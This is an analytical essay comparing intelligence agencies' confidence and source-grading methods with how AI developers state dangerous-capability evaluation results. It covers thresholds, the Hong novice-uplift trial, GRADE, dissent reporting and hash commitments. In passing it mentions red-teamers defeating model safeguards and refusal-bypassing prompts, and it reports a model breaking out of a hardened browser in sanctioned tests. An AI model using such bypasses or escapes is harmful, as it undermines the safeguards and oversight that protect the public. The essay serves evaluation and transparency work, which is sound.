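According to a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI (2024) released under a freedom of information request, most agencies agreed on three levels of confidence but disagreed about how to choose between them. All of them put the quality of the sources first. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Two agencies with identical evidence could therefore report different levels of confidence, and a reader would probably assume that they disagreed about the facts.

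The confusion between probability and confidence predates the directives. In the 1950s, "confidence" referred to margins of error around estimated numbers, such as Soviet production figures. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in the source material, but soon dropped it. In 2013, a deputy director, Robert Cardillo, responded to complaints from senior readers by ordering that the most important reports give probability and confidence in separate statements. The 2015 directive extended the rule to every agency, and agencies were still issuing new guidance on confidence at the end of 2018.

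Even with better definitions, analysts may still pair a likelihood with a confidence level that contradicts it. The paper gives the example of an analyst who writes that one country will almost certainly invade another, but with low confidence. It calls this nonsensical, because an analyst who distrusts the evidence can't justify a probability above 95%. Although likelihood and confidence are separate ideas, weaknesses in the sources that lower confidence should also make the probability less extreme.

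The paper offers four options without choosing between them: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it, or do nothing. It also reports, without giving a count, that analysts seem to default to "moderate", which would make the label nearly useless. The research ended in April 2019, so it can't show whether practice has improved since.

### The Admiralty code

An older system grades each piece of information with a letter and a number. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, date its widespread use in defence and security to the 1940s. The letter grades the source's record, and the number grades this particular piece of information. Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability* gives the version in a US Army field manual, which is roughly as follows:

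| Source reliability | Information credibility |
| --- | --- |
| A: reliable, with a history of complete reliability | 1: confirmed by independent sources |
| B: usually reliable, with minor doubts | 2: probably true; unconfirmed but logical and consistent with other information |
| C: fairly reliable, with some doubts | 3: possibly true; agrees with some other information |
| D: not usually reliable, with significant doubts | 4: doubtful; possible, but not logical |
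| E: unreliable, with a history of invalid information | 5: improbable; contradicted by other information |
| F: no basis for judging the source | 6: no basis for judging the information |

A report marked B2 comes from a source with a strong record and fits with other reporting, but nobody has independently confirmed it. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, by Pangea Research, points out that an analyst knows this before reading the report.

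Curveball's first reports are harder to grade. In early 2000, the Americans had no history with him, so his letter would have been F. The number depends on the content. His account was logical, and analysts who compared it with earlier intelligence found it plausible, but no independent source had confirmed it. That suggests a 2, for a combined grade of F2.

Another 90 or so reports should not have improved the source's letter grade, because a source earns a better letter when his claims turn out to be true, and nobody could verify these. The images of the wall should have worsened the number for his account of that site to perhaps a 3 or a 4. But if an analyst had counted the known fabricator as independent confirmation, the number would have improved to 1. The grade would not reveal that mistake, because the code records only the analyst's view of whether the sources are independent.

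The code would still have helped, because the estimate used the word "credible" for both the story and the man, and readers took it to mean that the man was reliable. A grade of F2 shows that the story is plausible but the man's reliability is unknown.

### B3 or C2?

Critics object that the grades are vague. The code gives no figure for "usually reliable", which could mean right 60% of the time or 95%. A source's reliability may also depend on the subject, but a single letter has to cover every subject. A clerk who has always been right about when trucks move may know nothing about what they carry.

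The code also has no rule for combining the two grades. B2 is better than C3 because it is better on both scales, but the code doesn't settle whether B3 is better than C2. If F and 6 are left out, there are 25 possible combined grades, which make 300 pairs. In 100 of those pairs, each grade is better on one scale and worse on the other, so the code cannot rank a third of the pairs. F and 6 add to the problem because they look like the bottom of each scale but mean "unknown". A new source marked F may well be better than a known liar marked E.

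Analysts are supposed to grade the source and the information independently, but they don't seem to. Studies of military graders since the 1960s have found that they rarely combine a high grade on one scale with a low grade on the other, and that they may use the source's reliability as a cue for the information's credibility. This is sensible in ordinary life, because a reliable person's claims are more likely to be true, but under the code it counts the source's reliability in both the letter and the number.

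People who read the grades have trouble too. In two experiments, Kelly and colleagues asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts to judge information that carried Admiralty grades. Participants rated its accuracy, its informativeness and how likely they would be to use it. They did this more than once, so the team could check each person's consistency.

Each person's repeated ratings agreed most when the two grades were moderately consistent with each other. They agreed less when the grades clashed, as one would expect, since the code has no rule for such cases. More surprisingly, they also agreed less when both grades were high or both were low. Ratings of trustworthiness depended more on the letter than on the number. But whether people would use the information depended on how accurate they thought it was, and neither trustworthiness nor informativeness predicted use. A grade can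 therefore change how much readers trust a report without much affecting what they do with it.

### Whether raters agree on a good report

ODNI uses Directive 203 both to guide report writers and to inspect finished reports. Its inspectors use a rating scale that describes poor, fair, good and excellent performance on most of the directive's standards. If two inspectors give the same report very different scores, the scores are a poor measure of its quality.

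Researchers measure this kind of agreement with the intraclass correlation, which normally runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than disagreements between the raters. By one common convention, a value below 0.40 is poor, 0.60 or more is good, and 0.75 or more is excellent.

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, describes the first experiments on the question. In the first, 41 postgraduate students rated 27 reports on invented intelligence problems, with three raters per report. They had about half an hour to study the scale and no training. The correlation was 0.29. In the second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on scores for a practice report. For the ten reports that had all three raters, the correlation was 0.61.

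The evidence that 45 minutes of training doubled the agreement is weak. The 95% interval around 0.61 runs from −0.10 to 0.89, so the result is compatible with no agreement. The team also chose the second set of reports because raters had disagreed most about them in the first experiment. Some of that disagreement would have been due to chance, so agreement would probably have risen on a second try even without training. The people who rated each report had also practised together, so they may have learned one another's habits as much as the scale.

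A larger experiment in Melbourne gave much more precise results. Fifteen people with experience of marking essays had two hours of training, and each then rated the same 64 reports over four days. The researchers calculated how reliable the scores would be if an agency used one rater or averaged several:

| Number of raters | Intraclass correlation | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.50 |
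| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.42 to 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.94 |

One rater alone is poor, and three together are just good enough. The improvement is what statistics would predict. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average of k raters should be about

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.37 and k = 3, this gives 0.64, close to the measured 0.61. Averaging works because one rater's harshness cancels out another's leniency.

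It does not cancel out mistakes that the raters share. In Melbourne, some raters complained that the scale rewarded box-ticking. One felt it gave too much credit for using headings to separate information from judgement, even when this was done badly. Another pointed out that a report could score highly without answering the question. Fifteen raters who all followed such a scale would give almost the same wrong score.

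Small changes to the scale can improve reliability as much as adding raters. When the researchers dropped the standard on visual material, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76, nearly the same gain as from doubling the number of raters. The standard on sources may need more work. In the second student experiment, practice did little to reduce disagreement about how well a report described its sources, although good source description was one of the main purposes of the reforms.

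These results may not apply to professional inspectors, because the raters were students and academics and the reports dealt with small, self-contained puzzles. Professionals have more experience, but real intelligence reports are harder to judge. According to Marcoci and colleagues, two of ODNI's inspectors rate each report independently and discuss their scores, and a third then checks the result, so the office already avoids relying on one person. ODNI's research agency paid for these studies, though the findings are unflattering to the office.

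Outsiders have had difficulty examining the scale. The document did not appear to be publicly available when van Gelder (2019) wrote *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, so he had to describe the scale before questioning its efficiency and its treatment of expertise.

### Have the rules improved intelligence?

The strongest critics of the reforms think Congress misdiagnosed the problem. Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued as early as 1978 that the worst intelligence failures usually come from the decision-makers who read the reports, and that better procedures for analysts can bring only marginal improvements. The Iraq case gives him some support, because no source descriptor would have stopped the war. When an American official raised doubts about Curveball just before it began, a CIA manager replied that the war would happen regardless of what Curveball had or hadn't told them.

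Other critics find the standards themselves unhelpful. John Gentry and Mark Lowenthal, both former intelligence officials, regard them as common sense that good analysts already followed. Lowenthal adds that the purpose of analysis is insight, which nobody can produce by following a procedure. But if the standards were too obvious to need stating, the untrained readers in the first student experiment would have agreed more about whether a report met them.

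Defenders reply that the agencies had discussed good tradecraft for 50 years but seldom written it down. Cardillo credited Directive 203 with bringing rigour and making analysts and their managers accountable. Richard Immerman, a historian who once held a senior post in ODNI, called some of the changes revolutionary. Even Gentry found that most of the officials he interviewed, especially the younger ones, viewed the directive positively. These are mostly the opinions of people who ran the reforms or worked under them, so they are better evidence that the rules are popular than that they work.

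Marcoci and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They think it unreasonable to expect a directive to prevent the next strategic surprise, but they read their own results as cautious support for the marginal improvement that Betts considered possible. Their view seems about right for the sourcing rules. Directive 206 would have given readers a chance to doubt Curveball, though it would not have made the analysts doubt him, since they had heard most of the warnings and explained them away.

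The claim that reports which meet the standards are also more accurate remains largely untested in public. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers have called the agencies' reliance on this claim a "massive institutional bet". Immerman mentions a few studies that seem to link good tradecraft to accuracy, but Marcoci and colleagues could not get access to them.

Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, concludes that the three tests agencies have used to judge reports are all flawed: whether a report met tradecraft standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. Careful sourcing doesn't guarantee that a report is right, a careless report can be accurate by luck, and a mistaken report can greatly affect a decision because it is persuasive.

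## Stating how sure the conclusion is

Developers and governments act on a claim such as "the model does not give serious help to novices", not on a score of 83 by itself, so a report has to explain how the evaluator got from the score to the claim. It should also make clear whether it is stating how likely the claim is, how good the evidence is, or how cautious the developer has decided to be.

### Ruling out and ruling in

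A rule-in threshold, the counterpart of a rule-out threshold, is a score high enough to show that the model has the capability. Few tests can support both thresholds.

Suppose that 2% of models with an ability would score below the threshold on an easy test, compared with 40% of models without it. An evaluator starts with a 50% belief that the model has the ability. Bayes' rule then gives the chance after the test:

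- low score: 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.40) ≈ 5%
- high score: 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.60) ≈ 62%

A low score on an easy test is almost conclusive evidence that a model lacks the ability. A high score is only weak evidence that the model has it, because most models without the ability also do well. On a hard test, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose 40% of models with the ability pass, and 2% of those without it. If the chance that a model has the ability was 50% before the test, a pass raises it to 95%, but a failure lowers it only to 38%.

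Weak elicitation can make a low score poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. If poor prompts made 20% of capable models score below the threshold on the easy test, instead of 2%, there would still be a 33% chance that a low-scoring model has the ability.

In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, 60% is the average score of science undergraduates, so a model that scores lower is clearly not an expert. The evaluator in the laboratory test also chose a threshold of 60, but in that test 60 was just below the experts' average of 65. If the experts' scores are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 9, about 29% of experts would score below 60. If 40% of models that lack the ability also score below 60, a score of 55 would lower the chance that the model has the ability only from 50% to 42%, so the evaluator was wrong to call it strong evidence. A threshold of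 47 would have been much better, because only about 2% of experts would score below it.

The mistake doesn't matter for a score of 83, which is far above both thresholds. Even a perfect score on this test couldn't show that a model gives novices serious help.

### Fixing the conditions in advance

An evaluator who has already seen a score of 55 can find a respectable reason to put the threshold at 50 or at 60. This is why McCaslin and colleagues want developers to register their thresholds before the test, and to do the same for the overall conclusion. In their example, a developer tells the British and American testing institutes beforehand that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of these five things happen:

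- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- Novices who use the model succeed more often by at least 30 percentage points.
- Red-teamers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal testers find a major increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel wants stricter safeguards.

Falsification conditions are results that would have changed the conclusion. A developer may depart from them if something unexpected comes up, but it should say so.

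For example, Anthropic's September 2026 card reports that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards took a test of running influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and the targets were simulated people. Those are good reasons not to conclude that the model has the capability, but they apply to any high score on that test. A developer that accepts them should therefore say before running the test that it can only rule the capability out.

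Rewording a threshold can have the same effect as moving it. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to describe help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now requires that the model could functionally replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new version looks harder to cross, because a model could help a moderately resourced team a good deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. When a developer rewords a threshold, it should judge at least one model by both the old and new versions.

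Anthropic has also moved away from fixed thresholds. *Section 2*, an outside summary of its card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall assessments of risk. This is understandable, since the model got top marks on many of the tests, and a test that every new model passes can no longer rule anything out. But an overall assessment is harder to prove wrong than a threshold, so evaluators have more reason to state what evidence would falsify it.

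### Likelihood, confidence or precaution

Under OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a novel attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI described its Astra model's position in four ways within a month, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) and *Safety overview* (3 September 2026). The table shows these descriptions alongside the wording in Anthropic's September card.

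| Finding | Wording | What it expresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Astra, 7 August | "cannot rule out" Critical | Precaution |
| Astra, 18 August | "preliminary evidence" that it "may meet" Critical | A possibility of unstated likelihood, with a hint of low confidence |
| Astra, 1 September | "We now believe" it meets Critical | Likelihood, apparently high |
| Astra, 3 September | "meets our Critical threshold" | A plain fact |
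| Mythos 5.1 on CB-1, summary | "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities" | Likelihood, apparently high |
| Mythos 5.1 on CB-1, main text | "conservatively treated" as having them, like earlier models | Precaution |
| Mythos 5.1 on CB-2, main text | "determined" that it does not cross | A decision |
| Mythos 5.1 on CB-2, summary | Falls short, "with some uncertainty" | Likelihood or confidence; readers can't tell which |

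"Cannot rule out" is compatible with a 5% chance or a 95% chance. Publishing that wording on 7 August was still reasonable, because OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before, from preliminary tests. The company also announced its response, which included pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

By September, OpenAI had much stronger evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

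These demonstrations are much stronger evidence than a benchmark score could be that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws. But the threshold requires "many" systems and no human intervention, while the post describes a few targets and leaves unclear how much the experts contributed. OpenAI may well be right that Astra crosses the threshold, but that conclusion is a judgment, and the post should have given a sentence or two of reasons for it.

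Anthropic's card states its CB-1 finding with two degrees of certainty in the table and a third elsewhere, where it concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. The summary gives the strongest version. Anthropic regularly uses precautionary wording, with similar terms for Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in October. In 2025, it could not rule out a comparable level of help from Claude Opus 4 and applied stricter safeguards. This approach lets the company protect the public without waiting for proof, but readers still don't know how likely Anthropic thinks it is that any of these models crosses CB-1.

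The CB-2 finding matters more because Anthropic concludes that the model lacks the capability. In June, *Claude Fable 5* called the same finding for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic based the finding for Mythos 5.1 on the model's weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

Some evidence in the September card points the other way. All five teams in the crop-fungus exercise had the model's help. Two included plant disease specialists, and three had only general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that generalists largely closed the gap in this exercise. Since CB-2 concerns the replacement of scarce experts, the summary of the finding should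 include this result alongside the weaknesses.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it notes that the finding depends heavily on human judgments, possibly from fewer than ten experts. It also estimates that on one automated test, the human participants had two to ten times the resources that the model had, so the model's score may be too low. Both are reasons for lower confidence. A clearer statement of the finding might run like this, with an invented probability:

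> It is very unlikely (5–20%) that Mythos 5.1 crosses the CB-2 threshold. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because it depends on a few experts. As a precaution, we are restricting access to the model's advanced biology abilities.

### A null result that leaves harm possible

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps novices is to have novices use it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were off.

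Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether they completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be from about 2% to 17%.

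The trial was too small to show that AI does not help novices make viruses. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the results were in, the team devised an analysis of all five tasks together. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The interval for the main measure happens to have the same upper limit, but it applies to the whole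 sequence rather than a single typical task.

An evaluator could also exaggerate the risk by leading with the most alarming of many comparisons. Here, that would be the statistically significant difference in growing cells among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

A fair summary would be:

> Four of 77 novices completed the sequence with AI, and five of 76 without it. The trial was too small to show whether AI gives serious help. Its results are compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate or making it 2.6 times as high. A later analysis suggests a modest but uncertain benefit on individual tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, so the result does not show that newer models are safe.

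Hong and colleagues are nearly this careful. They warn against treating their result as a worst case, and they disclose the study's low statistical power. But they write that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. That wording is slightly too strong, because their main result is consistent with a 2.6-fold increase.

To rule out serious help, an evaluator must first decide how much help would be serious, then check whether the whole interval falls below that level. If that level were a doubling of the success rate, this trial would not rule it out. Even if AI made no difference, a trial with a 6.6% success rate would need about 230 people in each group, three times as many as this one had, for a 50% chance that the top of the interval would fall below a doubling.

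### Lowering certainty for stated reasons

In medicine, the World Health Organization and many other bodies that write guidelines rate evidence with a system called GRADE. It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and observational evidence usually starts at low. Reviewers can then lower the rating by one or two levels for any of five reasons. They can also raise it, mainly for observational evidence, for reasons such as a very large effect.

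Suppose a reviewer used the Hong trial to support the claim that current AI models give novices no serious help in making a dangerous virus:

| Reason to lower certainty | What it means | The Hong trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the study could distort the result | Minor. Assignment was random and the assessors were blind to it, though participants knew their group. |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree without a good explanation | Hard to judge, because no other public trial is as large. |
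| Indirectness | The people, treatment or outcome differ from those in the claim | Serious. The models are old, the virus was harmless, and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. |
| Imprecision | The result allows very different conclusions | Very serious. Only nine people completed the sequence. |
| Publication bias | Studies with unwelcome results may stay hidden | Minor for this trial, which the team registered in advance. Developers may have unpublished trials. |

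The reviewer would probably lower the rating from high to very low, by one level for indirectness and two for imprecision. The rating would be low for the narrower claim that mid-2025 models did not help these novices complete these tasks, because indirectness would hardly matter. One trial can support two claims with different certainty, which is a good reason to rate the claim rather than the study.

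GRADE still depends on judgment, and two reviewers may disagree about whether a problem should lower the rating by one level or two. But they have to give their reasons, so a reader who rejects one step can work out how the rating would change. American intelligence agencies have no such shared method for setting confidence levels.

GRADE can't be applied directly to the laboratory test, because it rates estimates of an effect, such as how much a drug reduces deaths, and a benchmark score isn't an effect on anyone. There is also no agreed starting level of certainty for benchmarks. GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty are still useful as a checklist. Indirectness would usually be the most important, because most tests of dangerous abilities measure something easier or safer than the ability itself.

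A low certainty rating can also falsely reassure readers, because "low certainty that the model is dangerous" may only mean that nobody has run a good test.

### Model statements for the laboratory test

The evaluator can write a source statement and a conclusion the way intelligence analysts do, with likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. Directive 203 does not define confidence levels, so the conclusion includes a definition. All the evidence except the Hong trial is invented.

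The source statement:

> Our judgments depend mainly on one test of 100 private questions, which we wrote and ran over eight business days. The test is good evidence of how well the model explains failed experiments in writing, but weak evidence of what a novice could do with the explanations. Our judgment about novices relies on a small randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, which used mid-2025 models. The developer refused to let us fine-tune the model and did not send us its own biology results. One of our funders owns shares in a rival developer.

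The conclusion:

> It is very likely (80–95%) that the model can solve written troubleshooting problems at least as well as an experienced molecular biologist (Judgment 1). We have high confidence in this judgment, meaning that we do not expect further testing to change the probability much, because the model scored well above 12 such biologists and most of the errors we know of make its score too low. We fixed a rule-out threshold of 60 in advance. We now think it was too high, because many experts would miss it, and that only a score below 47 would have been strong evidence against Judgment 1. It is likely (55–80%) that the model would raise a novice's chance of completing a standard laboratory procedure by at least a quarter (Judgment 2). We have low confidence in this judgment, meaning that one good study could change the probability completely, because we have not tested it directly.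 A trial of this model would overturn Judgment 2 if the whole 95% interval lay below a 25% improvement. We recommend that the developer apply the safeguards it would use if Judgment 2 were certain.

Merging the two judgments into "we have moderate confidence that the model poses a risk" would hide the fact that the evidence is good for Judgment 1 but poor for Judgment 2. The decision about safeguards depends mostly on Judgment 2.

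The 55–80% probability in Judgment 2 is partly a guess. The Hong trial suggests a modest benefit from older models, and the evaluated model is probably more capable, but no formula converts this evidence into a probability. If the evaluator left the number out, readers would supply their own.

### Reporting dissent

ODNI's standards require analysts to tell readers about significant differences of judgment. McCaslin and colleagues give a detailed example for AI. Three of the eight core members of a safety team object to a "medium" risk rating. One is more worried by what people did in an uplift study than by its scores. Another wants four to six more weeks of red-teaming. The third thinks the model will improve faster after release than the team has assumed. An outside panel backs the majority by two to one, and the company keeps the rating but will re-evaluate the model sooner.

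A report should state how many people disagreed, which judgment they disputed and why, what evidence would settle the dispute, and what the developer did in response. A sentence like "Some members of the team had concerns" could hide the fact that three people had three different objections. The dissenters don't need to be named, but they should approve the wording, because the majority has an interest in making their objections sound weak.

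For the laboratory test, the entry might be:

> One of the five staff on this project disputes Judgment 2 and thinks it unlikely (20–45%). In the Hong trial, participants with AI found YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that novices mainly lack hands-on skills. She would change her mind if a trial with current models showed a clear benefit. We kept our judgment because newer models are better at interpreting photographs of experiments.

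Reports should also disclose disagreement among expert raters, which an average can conceal. The three chemists gave Mythos 5.1 ratings of 3, 3 and 0, which have a median of 3 and a mean of 2. A reader given only the median or the mean would not guess that one expert had found the model almost useless.

### Where the intelligence comparison fails

An evaluator can often repeat a test, whereas an agency usually can't rerun the event that an informant described. If the score of 83 is in doubt, a second run with fresh questions helps more than a careful description of the first. Source statements are therefore most useful for evidence from studies that nobody will repeat, such as a large human trial or a test of a version that the developer has since deleted.

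Another difference is that under the Admiralty code, an analyst grades someone else's information, while a developer that described its own evidence as "usually reliable" would be grading itself. Readers should ignore such a grade. The developer can still credibly state facts that count against it, such as a short test or a refused request, because it has no motive to invent them.

The public can't ask OpenAI or Anthropic for the underlying evidence, as intelligence readers with the right clearance can. A model report therefore has to include more of its evidence than an intelligence report does, or be checked by someone who has seen the rest. For Mythos 5.1, the LessWrong review calls for such a check by an outside assessor who would have access to all the non-public data behind the finding and could then publish a conclusion.

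Track records are the hardest part to transfer. Few evaluators have a long record, and many of their claims are never clearly confirmed or refuted. If a developer concludes that a model can't help make a novel weapon and nobody makes one, the developer may have been right, or nobody may have tried. Most evaluators would have to get an F, for unknown. They could start to build a record by publishing checkable forecasts, such as the score they expect from the next model or from an independent rerun.

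Critics of grading can argue that the effort would be better spent on releasing data. A grade does not show the reasons behind it, raters often disagree, and a company can choose flattering words. Anyone can use the counts that Hong and colleagues published to calculate the interval and decide whether "did not substantially increase" is too strong, which they could not do from a letter grade.

This is a good argument against letter grades but a weaker one against source statements. Some data on weapons would help an attacker, and a full rerun may not finish before a decision is due. Raw data also don't show who paid for the test or what the developer refused, and few readers have the time or training to analyse them. Evaluators should publish the counts and the results for each question wherever that is safe, and should always include a source statement, which takes only a paragraph.

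## Deciding what to withhold and saying so

Publishing the model's result on every question can be unsafe. If some questions in the laboratory test concern growing a dangerous virus, a full table of results would show an attacker which steps the model explains best. Publishing only "83%" avoids that risk, but readers cannot interpret the score. ISED recommends maximum transparency by default and deliberate decisions about the exceptions. The evaluator has to make those decisions one detail at a time, because most details of even a test of dangerous abilities would not help an attacker.

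### Four questions to ask

Before withholding a detail, an evaluator should ask what harm publication could do, who would find the detail useful, what readers would lose without it, and what could stand in its place. For the laboratory test, the answers might be:

| Detail | Harm | Useful to | Readers' loss | Substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions on growing viruses | Could help someone make a weapon | Attackers with some training | They can't tell whether the questions are realistic | A statement from a trusted body that has read them |
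| The other questions | Future models may train on them | Developers, perhaps without meaning to | They can't judge the difficulty | Examples written for publication |
| A prompt that defeats the model's refusals | Could unlock dangerous answers | Almost any attacker | They can't judge how hard the evaluator tried | The hours of work and the success rate |
| The model's internal design | A rival could copy it | Competitors | Usually little | A sentence on whether it affects the result |
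| The eight days of testing | None | Critics | A reason to doubt a low score | None needed, because the evaluator should publish it |

An evaluator who already knows a detail can easily overlook what readers lose when it is withheld. The more readers lose, the better the substitute for that detail must be. If a conclusion depends on test questions that no outsider has seen, the evaluator should either have an outsider read them or state the conclusion with less confidence.

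### Good reasons and a bad one

The strongest reason to withhold information is that it would help attackers. ISED warns that a full public account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would amount to a playbook for attacking it. A report can also draw attackers' attention to an ability they had not thought of using, which McCaslin and colleagues call an attention hazard. This reason for withholding is weak if the same information is in an ordinary textbook.

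The risk of contamination justifies withholding questions from anyone who trains models or might put the questions online, but not from a government institute that can store them safely. Once the evaluator retires the test, this reason no longer applies. Some evaluators publish their questions with a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps them detect whether a model has trained on the file, but only after the test has been contaminated.

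Trade secrets usually concern how a developer built a model or got a result from it, rather than the result itself. A developer may reasonably withhold the details of a fine-tuning method, but it can still disclose that it fine-tuned the model, how long the fine-tuning took and how many points it added to the score.

Embarrassment is not a valid reason for withholding a result, though companies have acted on it. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, and Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. No company will give embarrassment as its reason, so readers have to infer it. They can ask whether the developer would have published the same detail if it had been flattering. If a developer gave results by subject for its last three models and stops when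 one result is bad, commercial secrecy is an unconvincing explanation.

Some results are both embarrassing and dangerous, such as a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. The developer has a good reason to withhold the method, but not to hide that it exists. The developer can report, for example, that testers broke the safeguards in 12 hours, and give the details to a trusted institute.

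A report should give a separate reason for each omission. Readers can't tell from "withheld for security and commercial reasons" whether a detail could be published later or whether any outsider may see it now.

### Samples and statistics

A redacted sample question shows readers the format and rough difficulty, but not whether the other questions are as good, especially if the evaluator chose it. Random selection helps. Suppose ten of the 100 questions in the laboratory test are faulty. A reader who sees five questions chosen at random has a 42% chance of seeing at least one of the faulty ones, and the chance rises to 90% with 20 questions. But publishing 20 questions would expose a fifth of the test to contamination, so it would be better to show a sample of that size to a trusted body.

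ISED suggests synthetic examples for tests that are too dangerous to publish. These are harmless questions the evaluator writes to resemble the real ones. Readers can see how the marking works but must trust the evaluator that the questions are similar. The evaluator can support that claim by running the model on synthetic questions and comparing its scores on the two sets. If the model scored 83% on the real questions and 97% on the synthetic ones, the synthetic ones would be too easy to represent the test.

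Aggregate statistics can show a good deal about reliability without revealing any content. For example, the evaluator could disclose that the model got all four questions right on 16 procedures, three right on 3, two right on 4 and one right on 2. A reader can check that this adds up to 83 correct answers, calculate that the correlation within procedures is about 0.3, and widen the margin of error properly without learning what the procedures were.

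### Held-back questions

An evaluator can also publish some questions and keep the rest private, which allows the kind of comparison Epoch AI made with FrontierMath. If a later model does much better on the published questions, its score on the private questions is the one to trust.

The check is weak on a small test. If the evaluator of the laboratory test published 50 questions and held back 50, the standard error of the difference for a model that scores around 83% would be

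√(0.83 × 0.17 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.075, or 7.5 points

The gap would have to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant, and more once the evaluator allowed for the groups of four.

How much to withhold is unsettled. A developer can use published questions to generate similar ones and train on those, so ISED thinks that only withholding a large proportion of the questions would substantially reduce the risk. It wants impartial third parties, including the government institutes in its own network, to keep the private questions. That makes sense, since a developer that keeps the questions itself can't reassure anyone that it hasn't trained on them.

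### How a hash commitment works

A hash commitment lets an evaluator prove later that a document hasn't changed, without publishing the document now. It relies on a hash function, a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, or to recover a file from its string except by guessing the contents.

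For the laboratory test, the steps would be:

1. Before testing the model, the evaluator puts the questions, the marking guide and the rule-out threshold of 60 in one file.
2. It adds a long random number, called a salt, to the file.
3. It calculates the hash and publishes it somewhere that fixes the date, for instance through a government institute.
4. It tests the model and publishes the report.
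5. It gives the file and the salt to a trusted checker, or to everyone if the contents are harmless and the test has retired.
6. The checker calculates the hash again. If the strings match, the file is the one that existed before the test.

The salt prevents guessing. Suppose the evaluator had committed only to the threshold, a whole number from 0 to 100. Without a salt, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. The same is true if a developer publishes a redacted report with an unsalted hash of the full text. A reader who has everything except one blacked-out number can try each possible number until the hash matches. A salt of 256 random bits makes this infeasible because there are about 10⁷⁷ possible salts.

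A matching hash does not show that the questions were good, or even that the evaluator used them. A dishonest evaluator could publish three hashes, for thresholds of 50, 60 and 80, and later reveal only the threshold that suits the result. The report should therefore list every commitment the evaluator made for the test and state when the evaluator will reveal each file. An evaluator who may want to reveal individual questions can hash each one separately, with its own salt.

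### Attestations

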